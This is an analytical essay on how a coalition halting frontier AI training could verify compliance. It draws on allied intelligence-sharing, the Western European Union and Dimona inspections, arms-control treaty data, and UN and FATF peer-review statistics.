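None of the 13 paragraphs of the revised UKUSA agreement promises that the parties won't spy on one another, although Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published* describes the pact as partly a deal not to. The agreement does limit the duty to share to "foreign" communications, and it defines a foreign country as any country except the United States and the members of the Commonwealth. The duty therefore didn't cover what Britain and America learned about each other.

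The NSA papers that former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 include *SID Analysts Can Now Unminimize Incidentally Collected UK Contact Identifiers* (2007), which appears alongside part of a draft directive from 2005. According to the draft, the British and American governments had a "common understanding" that they would not target each other's citizens, but each reserved the right to do so when its national interest required it.

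Under the draft, the NSA could target people in a partner country with that partner's knowledge and help. It could also target them secretly if telling the partner would harm American interests, or if the partner had turned down a joint operation. The NSA's head of signals intelligence would have to approve any secret targeting, and the results would have to stay in channels closed to all foreigners. Since this was a draft, it is evidence of what American officials thought the understanding allowed, but it doesn't show that they ever used the exception against Britain.

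The 2007 memo describes a wider exception that did take effect, with British agreement but without the public of either country knowing. The NSA and the British liaison office let American analysts use British email addresses, internet addresses, and fax and mobile numbers that the NSA had picked up while pursuing other targets. A 2004 policy had covered only phone numbers. Analysts could use this information to trace who was in contact with whom, but still needed separate authority to target what Britons said or wrote. The Irish Times' *Secret deal was made to allow NSA store personal data on Britons* called the memo the first explicit confirmation that American mass surveillance had included British citizens.

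Germany, a NATO ally outside the Five Eyes, had less protection. In October 2013 Der Spiegel reported, based on Snowden's material, that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. *The NSA* (2014), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW, cites reports at the time that dated the tapping of her predecessor, Gerhard Schröder, to 2002. The Press Herald reported that the NSA had monitored the calls of 35 foreign leaders. DW's *No denial of spying on Merkel* (2013) reported that the White House said it was not tapping Merkel's phone but would not discuss the past.

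Merkel told reporters that "spying among friends - that doesn't work", according to European Sources Online's *Merkel's phone tapped by the US, Germany claims* (2013). The German and US governments then tried to agree on new rules. American officials refused to give up electronic spying in Germany, except on Merkel's own communications, the Deccan Herald reported. The talks had collapsed by the time Merkel visited Washington in May 2014, according to a New York Times report quoted in Statewatch's *U.S. and Germany Fail to Reach a Deal on Spying*. Germany's services had been using XKeyscore, an NSA surveillance program, so the cooperation and the spying had happened at the same time.

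Members of a halt coalition would probably watch each other too, whatever they said in public. This would give them some protection against cheating, but evidence from a tapped phone is awkward to use because producing it means admitting to the tap. A coalition could avoid some of this problem by agreeing in advance which kinds of remote watching were acceptable, as arms control treaties do when they protect national technical means. Members might accept satellite photography of their data centres much more readily than interception of their leaders' calls.

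### How a quarrel cuts off the flow

New Zealand lost part of its access to American intelligence in 1985 because of a dispute unrelated to intelligence. David Lange's government had banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, which in practice kept out much of the US Navy. That February, Lange said Washington would end joint exercises, phase out its training of New Zealand officers and share less raw military intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Lange Says U.S. Cuts Back New Zealand Military Ties*. Washington promised to keep supplying whatever intelligence it considered important for New Zealand's own security. In *New military bans 'not expected'*, a report from July 1986, Lange said New Zealand was still receiving intelligence that bore directly on its strategic position.

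The other members came under pressure to join in. Filer cites research that the NSA asked them to remove American content from what they gave New Zealand. Some officials in Washington wanted to cut all intelligence ties with New Zealand, according to the GCSB's first director, but the head of the NSA argued against damaging the five-country arrangement. New Zealand kept sharing its own intercepts with its allies, while its officials acknowledged that the GCSB could not manage if it lost all American help.

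The government responded by giving the GCSB more money and staff. In 1987 it decided to build a station for intercepting satellite communications, partly to depend less on other countries, and the station opened in September 1989. The two governments did not formally end the wider dispute until 2010, and in 2012 the American defence secretary announced full cooperation, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections.

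The United States suspended intelligence-sharing with Ukraine more abruptly, though only briefly, during a diplomatic confrontation in March 2025. Ukraine has never belonged to the Five Eyes, but it was fighting a war with American help, and this did not prevent the suspension. By October 2026, Euronews' *Could the US cut Ukraine off from vital military intelligence again?* (2026) was discussing whether another suspension was possible.

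The latest dispute involves Canada, a founding-era partner. In November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, imposed new limits on military ties with Canada in a classified memo, according to officials who spoke to the Washington Post, whose report appears in Newsday as *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026). Canada's defence minister, David McGuinty, had not seen the memo and insisted that the two countries still worked "hand in glove" (Percival, 2026, *Canada hasn't seen secret hegseth memo on military ties*).

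It is less clear whether Canada has lost any intelligence. *'Slap in the face'* (Chapman, 2026) summarises more of the Post's reporting. A Pentagon spokesman said the memo would not change intelligence-sharing, or cooperation through NATO and the joint North American air defence command. But an official from a Five Eyes country said that Americans had been sharing less on several platforms over the past year, without any formal change of policy. If this one anonymous official is right, the allies would have trouble proving it, since they have no way to check what the Americans are keeping back.

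A halt coalition that relied on shared intelligence would face the same risk. A dispute over tariffs or military bases could leave some members unable to tell whether the others were still complying, even if everyone was. The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes American allies as reassessing their intelligence needs and moving towards greater autonomy. New Zealand opened its new station more than four years after its dispute began, and a halt coalition might not have that long.

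### Looking for a data centre that nobody declared

UKUSA originally covered intercepted messages, which would be only part of the intelligence a halt coalition needed. Engineers at a secret site might discuss it on the phone, and a supplier might mention an unusual order. Other clues would come from satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments.

Satellites can photograph power lines, cooling equipment and building work. They are best at finding large sites. A site with 10,000 H100 chips needs seven megawatts for the chips alone, and more for cooling. One with 1,000 chips needs under a megawatt, less than many ordinary factories use, and could fit inside an existing building.

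Electricity records could help to narrow the search, because a training run draws a lot of power day and night. But so do cold stores, chemical plants and lawful computing, so the records would produce little more than a list of suspect sites. Inspectors could also compare shipping and sales records with a country's own register of chips. If a factory sold the country 50,000 chips and the register accounted for 49,000, inspectors would know to look for the other 1,000, but they wouldn't know where.

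These clues are most useful together. Suppose 400 buildings in a country draw enough power for a hidden site, and one of them contains one. If inspectors spent the MIRI draft's 20 yearly challenge inspections on buildings picked at random, they would have a 5 per cent chance of visiting the right one. If they first used images and delivery records to rule out all but 40, the chance would rise to 50 per cent.

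Inspectors would need the tip quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with 1,000 H100s could finish a banned training run in 12 days. If an intelligence service spent a month deciding whether to share its suspicions, inspectors might arrive after the model had been trained and copied elsewhere.

### Why a state might keep what it knows to itself

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often hold back intelligence about rule-breaking, even when they want to expose it, because doing so could reveal their sources and methods. The violator could then change its codes, find the informant or move its equipment out of a satellite's view.

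The 1946 UKUSA rules show how seriously agencies take the risk of exposing a source. In wartime, before acting against a target found through intercepts, officials were supposed to send a reconnaissance flight or take some other deceptive step, so that the enemy would have another explanation for the attack. Even then, a brief tactical advantage did not generally justify endangering a source. In peacetime, protecting the source was to come first. An unannounced inspection of a hidden data centre gives its owners the same kind of clue about a source as an unexpected attack gives an enemy.

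Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that can receive intelligence, analyse it and act on it without circulating it widely. They test the idea on the IAEA, using records of intelligence disclosures to the agency and cases of nuclear proliferation. After the IAEA improved its ability to protect intelligence, states shared more with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The increase in sharing is close to what the theory predicts, but the drop in suspected facilities is harder to attribute to confidentiality, because the Cold War ended and the IAEA gained wider inspection rights in the same period.

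The case of North Korea shows that such sharing can help inspectors work out where to look but can't guarantee them access. In February 1993 the IAEA's board met behind closed doors to look at American satellite photographs of places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The board asked for access to two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT.

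A halt coalition could apply Carnegie and Carson's remedy by giving its shared inspectorate a small intelligence unit with vetted staff and secure storage. The unit would need to keep its sources secret from member governments as well as the public. If the whole council had to examine the evidence before approving a challenge inspection, the suspected member's representative would see it too. A safer rule would let the head of the inspectorate order a limited number of visits without explaining what prompted them.

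The inspectorate could also disguise which visits followed a tip. If it routinely checked a random selection of warehouses and factories with high electricity use, the owner of a hidden site could not be sure that an informant had talked. These extra visits would cost money and annoy many innocent businesses, but they would occasionally catch a site that no intelligence service had noticed.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidential handling gives well-informed states quiet influence, since they choose which suspicions the inspectors hear about. Other members can't easily tell whether a tip is honest, selective or meant to embarrass a commercial rival. The unit should therefore treat a tip as a reason to investigate and base any formal finding on what its own inspectors see.

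### Relying on the best-informed member

In a coalition that included the United States, other members would probably depend heavily on American satellites and intercepts, as New Zealand did. In a coalition of middle powers without the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand might already hold American intelligence about a hidden site in another member country but be unable to pass it on without Washington's consent. Under the 1950s terms, Britain would need American approval to share even its own intercepts with an inspectorate that included German or Japanese officials. A US government that opposed the halt could refuse.

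The middle powers would do better to build a shared source of information that no outsider could cut off. Much of what they need isn't secret. The coalition could buy commercial satellite images, and its members could require electricity companies, customs offices and chip suppliers to send records directly to the inspectorate. These sources would provide several of the clues that narrow a search, and a diplomatic quarrel would be less likely to interrupt them. They would not replace an informant or a good intercept.

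Direct reporting would also help when the suspect is an ally. A government may decide that exposing an ally would do more harm than the violation, as the United States did with much of what it learned about Israel's reactor at Dimona. The NSA's draft directive would have withheld the results of secret spying on a partner from all foreigners, including the other partners. Under a similar rule, the agency most likely to discover an ally's hidden site might be barred from telling other coalition members.

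Withholding intelligence about allies could greatly weaken deterrence. Suppose an intelligence service has a 50 per cent chance of spotting a member's undeclared site, and inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of confirming it after a tip. If the service always passes on what it finds, the chance of exposure is 40 per cent. By Avenhaus's rule, this deters a state that would lose at least 1.5 times as much if caught as it stood to gain by cheating. If the service reports only half of what it finds about allies, the chance of exposure falls to 20 per cent, and the loss has to be at least four times the gain.

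More watchers would help if they worked and decided independently. With three services like the second one, there is about a 58 per cent chance that at least one would send a tip, and about a 46 per cent chance of exposure. But Five Eyes agencies share so much material that three of them may be relying on the same intercept, and their governments may have the same political reasons for silence. A coalition would get more protection from services outside the group, such as those of France or Japan, especially if they could send tips to the inspectorate without consulting the Five Eyes members.

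## Two allied inspections that saw little

Inspections among allies have sometimes revealed much less than the inspectors needed to know. Examples include the Western European Union's arms inspections from the 1950s on and American scientists' visits to Israel's Dimona reactor in the 1960s. These two cases were chosen because they went badly, so they can show how inspection among allies fails but not how often.

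### An agency to watch West Germany

In 1954 West Germany was about to rearm and join NATO, and the French wanted reassurance. Seven states (Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) formed the Western European Union under a revised treaty and gave it an inspectorate, the Agency for the Control of Armaments. All seven submitted to the agency, so France could watch West Germany without openly discriminating against it, according to the historian Jenny Raflik in *Arms control*. The agency checked that members kept their stocks of certain weapons within agreed limits and that West Germany was not making weapons it had renounced, including nuclear ones.

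Every year the agency sent each member a questionnaire about its weapons, arms production, trade and defence budget. It compared the answers with figures from NATO and with American and Canadian records of military aid. Teams of three experts then visited military units, depots and factories, after telling governments what they planned to inspect. About 20 experts in Paris did all this work. A minister told the House of Commons that their stock checks in 1958 covered 22 depots and 11 factories (Hansard, 1959).

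CVCE's *Armaments control*, a University of Luxembourg guide to the union's archives, summarises a report on practice inspections of French factories in spring 1958. The inspectors wrote that relations with the French authorities had been very friendly, but only because the agency had accepted the limits that the French imposed. In 1975 the head of the inspection division complained that a missile maker's sites had received less than 24 hours' warning, too little time to prepare their production figures, although short notice would have helped an inspector looking for violations.

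The treaty did call for irregular checks rather than routine ones. But the agency needed the consent of a firm and its government to enter a private factory until members ratified a convention protecting companies against abuses by inspectors. Members signed the convention in December 1957, but none had ratified it two years later. It was still not in force in 1963, when Britain suggested that the union's council stop mentioning how important it was. AI companies would probably ask a halt coalition for similar protection of their secrets. The coalition should include that protection in its founding agreement, because waiting for members to ratify a separate convention could delay surprise inspections for years.

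### What Britain and France kept out

Britain persuaded the others to limit the agency to the European mainland, in return for a promise to keep large forces there. In 1956 Britain let inspectors into a mainland depot, and they found the British very cooperative. Britain later argued that its mainland depots belonged to NATO, and Raflik notes that this considerably reduced the checks on them. By 1962 it was using this argument to keep inspectors away from its nuclear stores.

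France kept its nuclear weapons out of the inspections. Under the treaty, the council was to set a limit on a member's nuclear stocks on the mainland once "effective production" had begun there. The agency wanted to hire a nuclear expert to prepare for this, and in April 1959 every delegation was in favour except the French, who called the appointment premature. The agency still had no nuclear expert when it wrote its report on 1967, and it had not inspected any nuclear weapons.

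French officials reasonably complained that the limits would have applied only to French stocks, because the United States also kept nuclear weapons on the continent, outside the agency's reach. But the exemption France claimed for its warheads gradually spread to other equipment. In 1975 France refused to show inspectors its Pluton missile, and in 1979 it opposed an inspection of a unit that had nuclear launchers. The agency pointed out that it regularly inspected similar equipment in other member states. Exemptions could spread similarly in a halt coalition, from one secret military model to the data centre that runs it and then to other data centres on the same base.

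The agency also monitored only weapons meant for members' own forces, not those made for export. In 1970 an official wrote in an internal note that France had failed to declare some aircraft, including Mirage fighters built for Israel that a French embargo had kept in France, and suggested informally inviting the French to supply the missing figures. A coalition that restricted chip exports might also leave a manufacturer with unsold chips, so the coalition's register should include chips made for export.

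West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory, but the treaty did not stop it from helping to make them elsewhere. In January 1957 the French and German defence ministers secretly agreed to work together on weapons, including nuclear ones. Italy joined them in a second agreement that November. On the day they signed it, the French premier discussed nuclear cooperation with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and did not mention the agreement. The union learned of both agreements only afterwards. West Germany never got a bomb, but the episode shows why a training threshold should apply to any training run a member pays for or helps with, wherever the chips are.

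### The argument in Parliament

In December 1959 Vice-Admiral Hughes Hallett, a British MP who reported on the agency to the union's defence committee, complained in the Commons about the advance notice, the unratified convention and the missing nuclear staff (Hansard, 1959). He added that members had not yet fixed the size of their internal defence and police forces, so the agency had to accept whatever level each country declared. He still thought the members knew far more about each other's armed forces than independent powers ever had.

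The minister, Robert Allan, replied that the agency was working very well and had found no breach of the treaty. He said its inspectors could go into any part of these countries and demand to see any installation, which seems inconsistent with the need for a factory's consent. William Warbey, an opposition MP, asked what would stop West Germany from making nuclear weapons jointly with France. The agency had no way to count French nuclear weapons, but Allan answered that it would notice if France made more than its permitted number.

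The following May another minister, David Ormsby-Gore, said that "a friend and ally" needed different control arrangements from a political opponent. Denis Healey, for Labour, replied that control was pointless unless it was completely effective, whoever was being inspected (Hansard (1960)). Healey asked for too much, since even a modest chance of detection can deter a state that would lose a great deal if caught. Ormsby-Gore was right that a friend is less likely to cheat, but France had wanted the agency in case West Germany did not remain a friend, and inspectors who relied on friendship could give France little protection if that happened.

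The public learned little from the inspections either. According to Hansard (1959), the foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, had refused to publish the agency's reports on West German arms production because they were secret, although MPs could read its annual reports.

The agency did help with its original purpose. Raflik credits it with restoring trust between France and Germany, and finds that most of the conflicts inside it came from rivalry between France and Britain. West Germany took until the end of 1963 to raise its planned 12 divisions, so French fears that it would raise too many proved unfounded. But inspection probably deserves only part of the credit for the trust, because the agency started work in 1956 and by January 1957 the French already trusted the Germans enough to sign a secret arms pact with them.

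### Guests at Dimona

Israel was already concealing a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, when Allan also told the Commons that nobody could conceal the production of nuclear weapons, because it took enormous installations and vast amounts of electricity. The United States discovered the reactor late in 1960, and American scientists first visited it the following May. The two countries had no treaty of alliance, but President Kennedy spoke of a special relationship and a commitment to support Israel if anyone invaded it. The visits were inspections of one state by another, with no Israeli inspections of American sites in return.

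The second visit, in September 1962, lasted 45 minutes. Israel's foreign minister, Golda Meir, said the Americans had chosen to leave so soon, but the US ambassador disagreed. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington institute that publishes declassified documents, describes what followed. Kennedy demanded a visit every six months. In July 1963 he warned the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, that American support for Israel could be "seriously jeopardized" if Washington could not get reliable information about Dimona. After about seven weeks, Eshkol agreed to regular visits in principle, but not to two a year. George Ball, a senior American diplomat, suggested replying as if Eshkol had accepted two a year, and Kennedy's reply did not mention the difference. The Americans then visited about once a year until 1969.

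Kennedy's advisers based the six-month interval on how long a violation would take. A reactor like Dimona's would need new fuel about every two years for research, but about every six months if Israel was using it to make as much weapons plutonium as possible. In their memo, in Jewish Virtual Library's *JFK & Israel's Nuclear Program*, they added that IAEA rules required at least two inspections a year of such a reactor, with much fuller controls than Israel would allow. A halt coalition could set its own intervals the same way, but large sites could finish a banned training run within days, so automatic monitoring would be more practical than visits.

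Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for at least two days on site, access to operating records, independent measurements and a check on any plutonium. Eshkol refused. He said the Americans had to come as invited guests, not inspectors, because anything more would infringe Israel's sovereignty. Washington did not press him, according to the historians Cohen and Burr in *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (2021). Their account and the declassified reports make it possible to compare the teams' conclusions with what Israel was doing.

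| Visit | What the team concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| January 1964, 11 hours | It had seen all significant facilities | Israel was building a secret plant to extract plutonium |
| January 1965, 10 hours | Israel had no means of recovering plutonium | The plant was finished or nearly so |
| April 1967 | There was no sign of an intention to make weapons | Israel was weeks from assembling two nuclear devices |
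| July 1969 | It could not make a full examination | Israel had had nuclear devices for two years |

### The plant under the canteen

The plutonium plant was six storeys deep, beneath an ordinary-looking building near the reactor. The French company Saint-Gobain supplied it. The public learned of it only in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician, gave his photographs to the London *Sunday Times*. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that the building above held a canteen and showers, and that the Israelis bricked over its lifts before each American visit. He also reported, from anonymous Israeli sources, that they showed the visitors a fake control room.

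Edwin Kintner, a nuclear engineer who was on at least two of the teams, did not believe it. In *Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller* (1994), he said his team had searched the site thoroughly, asking for the keys to locked warehouses and climbing down into a waste store with a radiation counter. His memory was shaky, since the dates and teammates he recalled don't match the records. But the interview is good evidence that capable inspectors can search hard, find nothing and leave confident in their conclusions.

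A clean report from such a visit should have changed few minds. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a hidden plant exists, and a one-day visit has a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. One clean visit lowers the chance that the plant exists to 47 per cent. Six clean visits lower it to 35 per cent if each has an independent chance of finding the plant. If all six would miss the plant for the same reason, such as a bricked-up lift, the chance that it exists stays at 47 per cent.

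Checking the records did not help either. The 1965 team used them and a partial count to account for about 25 tonnes of uranium at Dimona. But Israel had also secretly bought 80 to 100 tons of uranium concentrate from Argentina, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel, the United States, and the Dimona Inspections, 1964-65* (2020). When the team asked about foreign uranium, its hosts said the question was outside the scope of the visit.

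### What Washington suspected

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* describes an American intelligence analysis that identified Dimona's purpose before any American had visited. By January 1963, however, American officials reported in an estimate that they had no evidence either way about a plutonium plant. The United States was relying on France, another ally, for information about the site, but French officials gave only partial and misleading information about what France had supplied.

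Suspicions did not always reach the inspectors. Floyd Culler, who led several of the teams, told Hersh that nobody had shown him the CIA's early analysis of digging at the site, although Kintner remembered thorough briefings. In February 1967 several Israeli sources told the US embassy that a plutonium plant at Dimona was finished or nearly finished. Two months later the visiting team unanimously found "no discernible evidence" of plans to produce weapons material, according to *Preliminary Report of the Visit to Atomic Energy Sites in Israel* (1967). A tip like the embassy's should have led to a search for one particular building, which is hard to do on a day's tour.

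Officials in Washington knew how weak the visits were. In February 1965 the State Department's executive secretary, Benjamin Read, sent the White House a memo titled *Dimona Inspection and Need to Implement Initiative to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation*. It warned that Israel might have hidden a decision to build nuclear weapons. The reasons for doubt included the team's lack of time and Israel's ongoing purchase of French missiles designed to carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The memo urged talks on bringing all of Israel's nuclear plants under IAEA safeguards, but it advised letting Eshkol postpone the next visit until after Israel's elections that November.

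The Americans also wanted to use the visits to calm Egypt. In 1963 the US ambassador in Cairo said past assurances about Dimona had helped, and Washington kept seeking permission to tell President Nasser what its scientists had found. Allies in a halt coalition might cite clean inspections of each other to reassure China. If those inspections were as shallow as the ones at Dimona, the allies could mislead China without meaning to, and China would have less reason to believe them afterwards.

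### Why the visits stopped

By 1969 many American officials believed that Israel had a bomb or soon would. Senior officials drew up plans to press Israel to stop, and some wanted to hold back its order of Phantom fighter jets. President Nixon would not use the jets as leverage. According to Burr and Cohen (2014), he overrode a near consensus among senior officials about the danger.

That July a team made the last visit. The Israelis restricted it so tightly that the US ambassador unsuccessfully asked Meir, by then prime minister, for another. Team members did not feel authorised to ask directly relevant questions. They concluded that their own government "is not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort", according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006).

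Nixon met Meir in September. No written record of the meeting is available, but later documents suggest that she promised not to test a nuclear weapon or announce that Israel had one. The White House then stopped pressing Israel and ended the visits. It didn't tell lower-ranking officials, and one of them was still trying to arrange another visit in June 1970. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was sure Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it.

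### Why the inspectors saw so little

Exemptions for the strongest members did the most damage in the Western European Union. Britain and France, the members with nuclear weapons, could keep them from the inspectors, and France had a similar exemption for defence under Euratom. Strong states escape inspection in wider agreements too, as the nuclear powers did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two rivals of roughly equal strength have some protection against this problem because neither will accept checks that the other escapes, but a coalition with one dominant member would lack that protection.

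Long notice and narrow access weakened both sets of inspections. Rivals have this problem at least as badly, since they have more reason to fear what inspectors will learn. Allies and rivals can remedy it in much the same way, by settling the terms of access in writing before the first visit. Cohen and Burr think the Americans might have had "a fighting chance" at Dimona with two days of full access, the right to take samples and a way to trace plutonium. But they call the failure practically unavoidable, because Washington would not press for those terms and did not realise how far Israel would go to hide the plant.

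Unwillingness to act on suspicion is mostly a problem among allies. Rivals sometimes keep quiet to protect a source or save a treaty they value, but they are more likely to accuse too readily. An unfriendly government with Read's list of doubts would hardly have agreed to a later visit. Better access would not have overcome this reluctance, since Washington did least about the Israeli bomb once it was most certain the bomb existed. A halt coalition could rely less on its members' willingness to confront each other by fixing some consequences in advance. For example, the MIRI draft's rule on switching off chips could apply automatically whenever a host cut a visit short or disallowed a question.

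## What statistics on treaties and peer review show

Nobody seems to have counted how often inspectors from allied states miss or overlook a violation. Such a count would help in judging how common failures like Dimona are. Researchers have collected statistics on some related things, including who inspects whom under arms control treaties and how gently governments criticise their friends.

### Who inspects whom in 33 treaties

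In April 2026 about 60 arms control professionals, students and young researchers spent two days searching the arms control data of the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University for lessons about AI. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report some of the results in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a short article from that June. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms, such as inspection rights, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

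In treaties between two states, the states inspect each other 95 per cent of the time, and an institution does the inspecting 4.9 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution does it 47.4 per cent of the time. The treaty may create the institution or use an existing one, such as the IAEA. The institutional percentages fit 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-state treaties and 18 of 38 in larger ones, so the multilateral figure is based on few cases. One treaty can also contain several mechanisms, so these 99 mechanisms are weaker evidence than 99 separate decisions would be.

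Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Two states can manage mutual inspection by themselves, but hundreds of inspections among many members are hard to coordinate. Governments also find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated. Both explanations are plausible, but slightly more than half of the multilateral mechanisms do not use an institution.

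None of this shows whether inspection is easier among friends, because the researchers sort treaties by the number of members, not by how friendly the members are. The best-known two-state treaties in the data bound the United States and the Soviet Union, so some of the difference between small and large treaties may be due to rivalry rather than size. The data also begin too late to include the treaties for the Western European Union (1954) and Euratom (1957). ABACC, which has two members and a common inspectorate, is an exception to the pattern.

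The findings on national technical means have the same limitation. The data contain ten clauses in which states promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote monitoring, and seven that forbid hiding things from such monitoring. All 17 come from treaties between two states. The researchers say a multilateral AI treaty that protected this monitoring would be novel. It would be unusual, but the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact states signed, contains both kinds of promise in Article XV. A halt coalition could adapt that text. But its purpose was to let two hostile blocs watch each other, so it is not evidence that allies would accept being watched.

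Institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors from another state do. The organisation that watches for nuclear tests, for example, has a network of 337 facilities. A standing body may be better able to pay for permanent equipment, or governments may prefer a neutral body's camera to a rival's. Because a halt would need continuous monitoring, either reason would favour a common inspectorate. But states can also watch each other continuously if they are willing to post people abroad. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

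Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that states have tended not to call for challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a great power as its patron. This bears more directly on allies, but they give no figures, so it is unclear how strong the pattern is.

### How gently friends criticise each other

The best numbers on leniency come from human rights. Since 2008, UN members have taken turns to answer for their human rights records in the Universal Periodic Review. Other governments make recommendations, and the government under review says publicly which it accepts. Terman and Voeten's *The relational politics of shame* (*Review of International Organizations*, 2018) analyses 41,066 recommendations from the first 20 sessions.

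Each recommendation has a severity grade from 1 to 3. Grade 1 recommendations praise a country or ask for very little, such as sharing its best practices, and governments accepted 96 per cent of them. Grade 2 recommendations offer general encouragement, and governments accepted 84 per cent. Grade 3 recommendations ask a government to change its behaviour, and governments accepted only 56 per cent.

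Terman and Voeten then looked at ties between reviewers and the countries under review. They measured political affinity by how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly, and also recorded formal alliances, arms sales and aid. Their method accounts for how blunt each government is in general and how much criticism each country attracts overall.

| Reviewer's tie to the country under review | Change in average severity | Change in acceptance, all recommendations | Change in acceptance, grade 3 only |
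|---|---|---|---|
| Political affinity higher by one standard deviation | −0.13 | +6 points | +8 points |
| Formal military alliance | −0.04 | +1 point (not significant) | +2 points (not significant) |
| Reviewer supplies arms to the country | −0.03 (not significant) | +5 points | +6 points |

A standard deviation is a common measure of how widely countries differ. A fall of 0.13 in average severity is equivalent to a reviewer making 13 of every 100 recommendations one grade milder. For a military ally, the equivalent is only four in 100. Allies also tend to vote alike at the UN, which makes the effects of alliance and voting hard to separate. When Terman and Voeten left voting out, allies' recommendations were 0.06 grades milder on average and three percentage points more likely to be accepted, or four points for grade 3 recommendations. All of these differences were statistically significant.

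Allies did criticise each other. They made 1,454 of the grade 3 recommendations, roughly 9 per cent of the total. They were also more likely than other states to speak at each other's reviews, but sometimes they spoke to help the state under review. At Tunisia's review in 2008, less than three years before Tunisians overthrew their government, 64 states spoke and more than 50 congratulated the country on its human rights performance. Japan, which gave Tunisia aid, called it a model of democracy, and France avoided the subjects of torture and free expression.

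Governments seem to take a friend's criticism more seriously. They accepted 56 per cent of grade 3 recommendations overall, so an extra eight points would raise the figure to about 64 per cent. Terman and Voeten argue that a government can dismiss a rival's complaint as an attempt to embarrass it, but a friend's complaint suggests that the relationship might suffer. This fits Calvert's theory of biased advice.

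A less flattering explanation is that friendly governments may know what another government is ready to concede and ask only for that. The researchers controlled for severity and for eight broad topics, but these categories are too coarse to rule this out.

Accepting a recommendation is also only a promise to carry it out. Terman and Voeten cite a count in which governments had at least partly carried out 48 per cent of accepted recommendations within two and a half years, against 19 per cent of the others. Some of that gap must come from governments accepting recommendations they already meant to carry out.

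### What friends choose to talk about

Average severity can miss another kind of leniency, in which a reviewer criticises a friend harshly but only on safe topics. In *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, Terman and Byun found that states tend to criticise friends on safe topics and rivals on sensitive ones. Acceptance varies widely by topic. In Terman and Voeten's figures, grade 3 recommendations about women, children and trafficking were 16 points more likely to be accepted than the baseline, while those about migration were 12 points less likely.

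Inspectors from an ally could do something similar in a halt. They might write severe reports about late paperwork and badly locked server rooms but never ask about the computing cluster on a military base, and a count of their complaints would make them look strict. A coalition could prevent this by giving every inspector the same list of questions, including the awkward ones, and publishing which went unanswered.

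Rivals tend to be harsher reviewers. Jang and Woo (2025), in *Who gets picked on and why?*, found that North Korea condemns states more often, and praises them less, when they vote differently from it at the UN or have imposed sanctions on it. North Korea is an extreme case, but it shows why a difference between friends' and rivals' reviews is hard to interpret. Friends may be too soft and rivals too harsh, and Terman and Voeten's figures contain some of both.

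Harsh criticism may not achieve much either. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that adversaries are quick to condemn abuses but often provoke a counterproductive response, and told UChicago News that shaming often leads to a backlash and worse human rights practices. An accused member of a halt coalition might similarly find it easier to defy a rival than a friend whose support it needed.

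### When a bad review costs money

A government that rejects a UN recommendation usually loses little. Countries have more to lose in reviews by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring and a blacklist for the worst cases. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank study from April 2026, estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Other evidence on the financial damage is mixed.

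Under the FATF's system, experts from several member countries assess another country by visiting, interviewing officials and companies, and rating both its rules and how well they work. FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* says the country under review counts as compliant only if it can prove this to the other members. The MIRI draft's rule on switching off chips likewise puts the burden of proof on the operator.

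The FATF's secretariat and its plenary, the meeting of all members, can adjust the assessors' ratings of effectiveness, according to *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (Littrell, 2021). Littrell ranked 106 countries and territories by their ratings as of April 2021 and found some odd gaps.

| | Rank for rules | Rank for effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 | 4 |
| New Zealand | 72 | 6 |
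| Australia | 81 | 13 |
| Canada | 83 | 24 |
| Iceland | 10 | 78 |
| Cayman Islands | 4 | 74 |

The four countries at the top belong to the Five Eyes, and reviewers seem to have forgiven their weak laws, but friendship is not the only possible explanation. Iceland is also a FATF member and a NATO ally, and it did badly on effectiveness despite good laws. Rich countries can also afford better police and bank supervisors. In an analysis of 61 countries, Littrell found that countries ranked about eight places higher on effectiveness for each doubling of income per person. After allowing for income, size, laws and small-island status, the four countries ranked about 16 places higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.

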